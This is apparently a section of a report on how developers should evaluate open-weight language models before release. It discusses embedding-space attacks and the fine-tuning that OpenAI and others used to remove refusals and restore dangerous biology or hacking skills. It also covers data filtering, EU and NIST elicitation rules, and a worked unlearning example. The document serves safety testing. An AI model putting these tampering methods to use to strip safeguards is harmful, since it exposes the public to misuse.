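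Before releasing weights, a developer has to evaluate the models that other people could make from them, as well as the one it plans to publish. An embedding-space attack can help with this, but the developer learns much more from a successful attack than from a failed one.

### Why success counts for more than failure

As before, F is the highest harm score that an attack found, S is the highest that any input vectors could reach, and R is the highest that anyone could reach by changing the weights. They always satisfy

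F ≤ S ≤ R.

If F is high, R must be high too, and anyone who downloads the model can run the same attack. A successful embedding-space attack is therefore enough to show that refusal training won't protect the model. If F is low, R can still be anywhere from F to 1, so a failed attack doesn't show that the release is safe.

A developer who trusted the results of the first embedding-space attack on the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 would have published a model that a better attack broke on every request.

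An embedding-space attack counts as a success only if the responses contain real answers that the attack vectors didn't supply, since an attacker who already has the answers hardly needs the model. A success shows that refusals won't stop users from getting the information stored in the model. It doesn't show that the release is dangerous, because there may be very little of that information.

The outcome of an embedding-space attack is easy to guess for most models. Unlimited attacks succeed on nearly every refusal-trained model, and the *TamperBench* researchers successfully tampered with every model they tested. Some open-weight models barely refuse even without an attack. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit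 SaferAI gave it. A developer can save effort by assuming that refusals will disappear and testing what the model can do without them. The attack is more useful when a developer claims that a safeguard survives tampering, because a single clear success refutes the claim.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI took roughly this approach before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of other open-weight models, such as Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

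Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, further with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they also gave it a web browser and trained it to answer specialist questions and find deliberate errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

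OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what people could get from it by jailbreaking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below that level too.

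| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
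| Four outside tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. On the written-answer test, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. Taking the most common answer from several runs did not improve its scores.

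The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which extra practice on security puzzles didn't fix. Wallace and colleagues estimate the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching code for flaws in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

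According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. These findings contributed to the decision to release.

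The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but the best model one team managed to train gives only a lower bound on R. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete and that they gave the model only simple tools. They also didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. A real attacker might therefore do better.

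Another limitation is that Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more capable relative to them than it is. The conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk is therefore better supported than the conclusion that nobody could train it to High capability. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own product, although the non-profit SecureBio took part in the outside biology tests.

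Wallace and colleagues do not report an embedding-space attack. Such an attack would probably have added little, because fine-tuning had already removed nearly all refusals. The model also reasons at length before it answers, which makes the attack harder to run.

### How much later training can add

OpenAI's weak result in cybersecurity may not hold for other models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 and in October 2026 announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes as K3 with substantially more post-training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro trained without any safety cuts solved 90.5%.

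Anyone with K3's weights, Moonshot's data and Moonshot's computers could in principle have made the same improvement. Very few attackers have those resources, so the 90.5% is better evidence about R than about likely misuse. But it shows that a model's score on release day can be a very poor estimate of what further training could achieve.

The security team MopMonk AI made a smaller but still large improvement to another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by training it further. *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the model's pass rate on ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits, rose by nearly 60% to 24.3%, which implies a starting point of about 15%. The team presents the model as a tool for defenders, but an attacker could use the same approach.

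### What Moonshot and Amazon published

Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing the model. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed this ability rising as post-training grew, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. The released model solved 81.0% of the exploit tasks within three attempts.

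The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57-point rise, or about a sixth. But they moved K3.1 Pro from above to below another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Moonshot measured at 85.7%. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

This comparison is valuable because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard. But it measures the model only as released, so it doesn't test tampering, and someone with the weights could train the model on security data again. The uncut version's 90.5% is a rough guide to what that person might recover. Maier describes the cuts in detail but mentions no attempt to measure how much capability fine-tuning would restore or how quickly.

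Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December and argued that open weights put customers in control, because they can run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. The announcement's detailed scores for coding, science and office work are useful to customers, but they don't show what someone could achieve by customising the model to do harm.

### Leaving the knowledge out

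A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead of suppressing it after training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training set. In the last phase of training, a weaker filter used a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and put them back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and caused no noticeable loss of other abilities.

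They then tried to get the biology out of the filtered models:

| Attack | Effect on filtered models |
|---|---|
| Sixteen sample questions and answers in the prompt | More resistant than the unfiltered model, less than circuit-breaker models |
| GCG | More resistant on average than circuit-breaker models |
| Latent-space attack | Worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not without visible options |
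| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No recovery |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology text | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answered well |
| The same passage, after fine-tuning | Answered well, even with circuit breakers added |

None of these is strictly an embedding-space attack, but the latent-space attack comes closest because it optimised perturbations at five depths in the model, beginning with layer 0. It raised scores when the model could compare the four options, but not when the model had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbations led the model to use general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who used only the first format could have wrongly concluded that the model's knowledge of biology had survived filtering.

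Filtering was much more durable than circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology soon undid the circuit breakers but didn't affect the filtered models. The filtered models also withstood over ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models protected only after training.

Even so, the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can do that can easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably need rarer expertise. Their models were also small and not very capable. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, so a large model might infer missing facts that these could not.

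Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. T, the worst case over text, includes prompts with a dangerous paper pasted into them, so it can be high for any model that reads well. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the information could read it without the model's help. This is a fair point about looking up facts, but it is less convincing when the model can explain the paper to a novice or combine it with twenty others.

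O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking may be hard to filter out because much of it relies on ordinary programming skill, which could help explain why Moonshot's cuts had such a limited effect.

The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI cut several biology data sets by about half for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model without those cuts, and found no clear difference in biology performance. The two models may differ in other ways, but a model can presumably learn a fact from half as many documents.

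### Added risk and total risk

Even if a model can do some harm, a developer may have good reasons to release it. O'Brien and colleagues mention transparency, research and a wider distribution of power. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Amazon's customers want to run a model without depending on the company that made it.

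Supporters of release also argue that a developer should count only the risk that the new model adds:

added risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one inconveniences legitimate users and hardly affects attackers. OpenAI gave comparison with existing open models more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights. For example, by Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on exploit tasks with the cuts, and would have scored 4.8 points above it without them. A proper comparison would fine-tune both models first, since attackers can.

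Moonshot also defends the release on the grounds that K3.1 Pro is still weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But a closed model's developer can monitor its users and block those who attempt attacks. Releasing a model's weights could therefore add a lot of risk even if the model is weaker than every leading closed model.

Small increases can also add up. If every developer considers it acceptable to exceed the best open model by five points on some dangerous capability, then after ten such releases the best open model scores 50 points higher, although no single release broke the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. A fixed limit on capability would stop the increase, but a developer who respects it may have to withhold a model while a competitor releases a similar one.

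The benefit of withholding a model's weights depends partly on how soon an open model matches it. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

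These estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. Amazon's results show a similar pattern: Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, 77.9% to 71.3%, but lost on Amazon's private software-engineering test, 58.6% to 85.3%. The lag in dangerous abilities may therefore be longer than public scores suggest, though not necessarily for every ability.

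A short lag supports both sides of the argument. If a comparable open model will appear within a few months anyway, one developer's decision to withhold changes little. But the safeguards on closed models then keep a new capability out of general circulation for only those few months, which is all the time defenders have to prepare. Defenders may already need that time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases.

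Developers can't undo the release of open weights, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is uncertain. A developer who withholds a model for three months to run better fine-tuning tests loses three months of benefits but can still release it afterwards. The case for waiting is weaker if a model with similar abilities is already available, and much stronger if the new one would be the first open model with a dangerous capability.

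## What evaluation standards ask for and what a report should state

OpenAI decided for itself how hard to attack gpt-oss before releasing it. Official rules and guidance now address how hard developers and outside evaluators should try to bring out a model's capabilities, and some recommend fine-tuning. None of those described below requires or recommends embedding-space attacks by name.

### Official requirements on elicitation

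The most detailed requirements are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code promise to test their most capable models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each scenario they consider. A company worried about a skilled criminal group must therefore be able to get as much out of the model as that group could. The Code's examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, better tools and more computation while the model answers. Signatories must also check whether their safeguards survive "adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks.

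The Code's appendix on evaluations doesn't mention embedding-space attacks, but it says evaluation teams should have access, "as appropriate", to the model's activations and gradients and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An embedding-space attack needs little more. The Code also defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice, so a company could hardly dismiss the attack just because few others use it. It could more reasonably argue that fine-tuning usually reveals more of what the model can do.

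The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code, according to the Commission's guidance on the Act. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

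In the United States, the closest equivalent is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) from NIST, the federal standards agency. It recommends that developers maximise a model's performance on test tasks, including by fine-tuning it. If attackers could use more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the evaluators should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". For safeguards, NIST suggests considering every level of access an attacker might have, from a text interface to the weights, and finding the lowest level at which a red team succeeds. Reporting an embedding-space attack this way is helpful because it shows that the attack needed more access than a text interface provides.

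These guidelines are voluntary and still a draft. In early December 2026, NIST's list of publications and news showed no version later than the second draft, from January 2025. The agency has since turned to other parts of evaluation. Its draft on measuring uplift, the extra help people get from AI, is open for comment until February 2027.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but much less specific about testing. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law leaves the choice of elicitation methods to developers.

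The most practical advice for outside evaluators is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, then 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It refers readers to AISI's elicitation protocol for more on this three-way split.

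Red-teaming is outside the Network's scope, so the advice covers neither jailbreak tests nor embedding-space attacks. The advice also uses "upper bound" loosely. In its example, an evaluator adjusts the prompts over successive runs to measure the upper bound of a model's capability, but this procedure gives only a lower bound.

### Matching an attacker or testing beyond one

The advantage of matching a realistic attacker is that the result describes something that could happen. If a model misbehaves only in a test that no user could carry out, the company may withhold a useful product or train the model to refuse too much. The Code and the Network also call for test conditions that resemble real use, and a sequence of optimised vectors is unlike anything a customer would type.

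Che and colleagues would instead test beyond what attackers are likely to do, as engineers test structures beyond their expected loads. This is attractive because evaluators don't know what attackers will do. NIST acknowledges that an organisation may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, infrastructure or rare expertise. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but a published model may face attackers for years.

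An evaluator who matches today's attackers may underestimate future ones, because people may discover new ways to misuse a model after its release. Partly for this reason, NIST suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the estimated risk and the risk anticipated in the real world. It advises a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain.

The engineering analogy is limited, though. A beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 10, because both tests apply the same kind of load. An embedding-space attack applies a different kind of stress from a text attack, and nobody has a formula for converting one into the other. In the biology experiments, the embedding-space attack was not stronger than the text attacks on average.

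Failing an embedding-space attack test is less informative than passing it. A model that fails may still resist weaker attacks, just as a beam that breaks under 20 tonnes may be safe under 10. Unlimited embedding-space attacks defeat nearly every refusal-trained model, including some that resist text attacks fairly well. A regulator who required models to withstand such attacks would block almost every chat model, including those whose weights stay on the company's own servers. The objection that the test exaggerates risk for text-only models is therefore correct when the safeguard is refusal training. It is weaker when a developer says that a model lacks some knowledge altogether, because a model that really lacks it could pass.

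When people can reach a model only through text, an evaluator can still go beyond a realistic attacker by giving a text red team more attempts, better experts or more information about the safeguards. NIST also suggests dividing a difficult task into smaller pieces for the red team. These tests are easier to interpret than an embedding-space attack, though they can still miss an unusual prompt. For such a model, a successful embedding-space attack is a reason to do more text testing on that subject, but it is not enough by itself to justify keeping the model off the market.

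For an open-weight model, the two principles mostly lead to the same tests, because a realistic attacker can optimise vectors and change the weights. Even testing only what such an attacker can do would improve on past practice. Che and colleagues note that Meta's red-teaming before the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not reportedly include tampering attacks. In their experiments, fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps.

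A company that keeps its weights private should test for tampering too if it expects determined thieves.

### What access outside evaluators get

Most outside evaluators can't run an embedding-space attack on a closed model because they have only a text interface. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 that such black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Evaluators who see only outputs may miss failures that gradients would help them find, and have little way of telling why a model gave a response. Access to the weights would also let them fine-tune the model.

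Developers have good reason to be careful, because every additional person or interface with access to a model's internals is another way for the weights to leak. Under the Code, signatories should weigh these risks and take suitable security measures when they give evaluators deeper access.

The formal position of outside evaluators has improved since that argument appeared. Signatories of the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and to give those evaluators adequate access, time and information. They also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. But the words "as appropriate" leave the company much of the decision about whether to provide access to gradients. A company can also skip outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one it has already judged safe, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators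 and found none, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days.

The Commission's own powers are much stronger. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request a model's weights, or access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. The Commission can ask for any level of access that the company's employees have, and can require the company to switch off logging that would record the tests. The weights or sufficiently deep internal access would be enough for an embedding-space attack. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

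These powers belong to the Commission and the independent experts it appoints, so they don't help an academic or a non-profit working alone. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can use them to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It may lack the staff to use them often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

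Technical arrangements could reduce the conflict between access and security. NIST's AI centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data and models without handing over copies. For an embedding-space attack, an evaluator could submit the requests, targets and settings, have the company run the optimisation on its own computers, and receive only the responses and scores. The evaluator would have to trust the company to run the attack properly, but could check this by including a model with a known hidden capability among the tests.

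### What to report

Without knowing how an evaluator ran an attack, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a safe model or a poor search. *TamperBench* describes the same problem in research on tampering, where different teams use different attacks, datasets and measures, and other researchers have overturned some of their conclusions. The weaknesses in the bounding argument and the experiments suggest seven things that a report should state:

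| Item | What to state | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Whether attackers can only type or also have the weights, and whether their prompts may contain the answers | Which users the result covers |
| Perturbation | The number and position of the vectors, and any limit on how far they may move | Which text prompts the search included |
| Search effort | Steps, starting points, settings tried and responses per request | Whether a failure might be the optimiser's fault |
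| Held-out tests | Which questions the evaluator used to optimise, to choose between runs and to produce the final score | Whether the attack works on new questions |
| Control model | The result of the same attack on a model that never learned the subject | How much of the gain the attack supplied |
| General ability | Scores on ordinary tasks with the vectors in place, or after fine-tuning | Whether the attacked model is still useful |
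| Fine-tuning | The data, number of trials and best score | What someone with the weights could achieve |

If an evaluation measures the knowledge stored in an unlearned model, the report's threat model should explicitly exclude prompts that contain the answers. Otherwise, a claim about "any prompt" would be false.

Search effort is hard to judge from the number of steps alone. Trying the same attack on a password-locked model helps, because the evaluator knows what performance the attack should recover. The evaluator should also report every setting tried, including those that failed, and how many responses count towards one success. *TamperBench* reports both the most damaging attack on each model and the average over all malicious attacks. The average gives some idea of how much an attacker would have to search.

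The held-out questions keep luck from inflating the score, because the best run is chosen on one set of questions and scored on another. Suppose an evaluator instead starts the attack from 20 different points and uses the same 500 questions to pick the best run and to report its score. Even if all 20 runs were equally good, the chosen run could score up to about four points too high by chance.

Measuring general ability matters for embedding-space attacks as well as for fine-tuning, because optimised vectors can garble a model's answers. *TamperBench* uses 560 questions from MMLU-Pro to check for damage from tampering. When a model's score on these questions fell by at least 10%, its scores on four other tests, including tests of conversation and coding, usually did too. One broad test is therefore a reasonable check for serious damage, though a model might keep its score and lose some other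 ability.

An evaluator can report all of this without publishing the vectors or the harmful responses. Under the Code, signatories may likewise omit from their public summaries anything that would undermine their safeguards.

### An invented evaluation

Suppose a company has trained a chat model to remove its knowledge of how to bake bread. The company plans to offer the model through a text interface and is considering publishing the weights. An evaluator wants to measure how much of that knowledge remains, and excludes prompts that contain baking instructions.

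The evaluator splits 700 four-option questions into 100 for optimising the vectors, 100 for choosing between runs and 500 for the final score. The attack uses the same 32 vectors for every question, half before it and half after it, with no distance limit and 20 starting points. The evaluator also locks a copy of the original model behind a password. This copy scores 70% with the password and 64% with the attack.

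The control model has the same design and training as the original, except that its developers left out all text about baking. The original model scored 72% before unlearning. The results on the final 500 questions are:

| Attack | Unlearned model, baking (%) | Control model, baking (%) | Unlearned model, general test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 | 60 |
| Best of four text attacks | 33 | 30 | 60 |
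| Embedding-space attack | 46 | 38 | 57 |
| Fine-tuning on 50 baking examples | 61 | 39 | 59 |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 baking examples | 70 | 66 | 52 |

The embedding-space attack added 19 points to the unlearned model's score. Without the control, this would look like the recovery of over 40% of the 45 points that unlearning had removed. But the attack also added 12 points to the score of a model that knew nothing about baking, probably by teaching both models to guess better. The difference between the gains is

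(46 − 27) − (38 − 26) = 7 points.

If the four scores are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 4 points, so the result of the embedding-space attack is only weak evidence that the unlearned model still contains knowledge about baking.

Fine-tuning on 50 examples provides much stronger evidence. It added 34 points to the unlearned model and 13 to the control, a difference of 21 points, or about five standard errors. The unlearning evidently suppressed much knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples produced the highest score, but it added nearly as much to the control as to the unlearned model, so most of that gain could have come from teaching the model new knowledge. It also lowered the general score by 13%, which would exceed *TamperBench*'s 10% limit.

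The evaluator can tell the company that unlearning won't stop people who have the weights from recovering the model's baking knowledge. Anyone with 50 suitable examples could fine-tune the model to score at least 61%, with hardly any loss of general ability. Fine-tuning did better than both the text attacks (33%) and the embedding-space attack (46%), so those two scores are irrelevant to the company's decision.

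For the text interface, the evaluator can report that none of the four text attacks got above 33%, but can't say that no prompt will get above 46%. The embedding attack fell about 6 points short of the password-locked model's known performance, so the optimiser doesn't always find the best vectors. If the company wants a conservative estimate, the fine-tuning result of 61% is better, since fine-tuning nearly always matched or beat text attacks in Che and colleagues' experiments. However, that pattern comes from other models, and the 61% is for choosing the right option out of four, which is easier than explaining how to bake a loaf.

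If the embedding-space attack had reached only 29%, the advice about publishing the weights would be the same, because 50 examples would still restore most of the lost score. The result would be slightly more reassuring about the text interface, since the same attack had recovered most of the locked model's hidden performance, but the evaluator still couldn't call 29% an upper bound.
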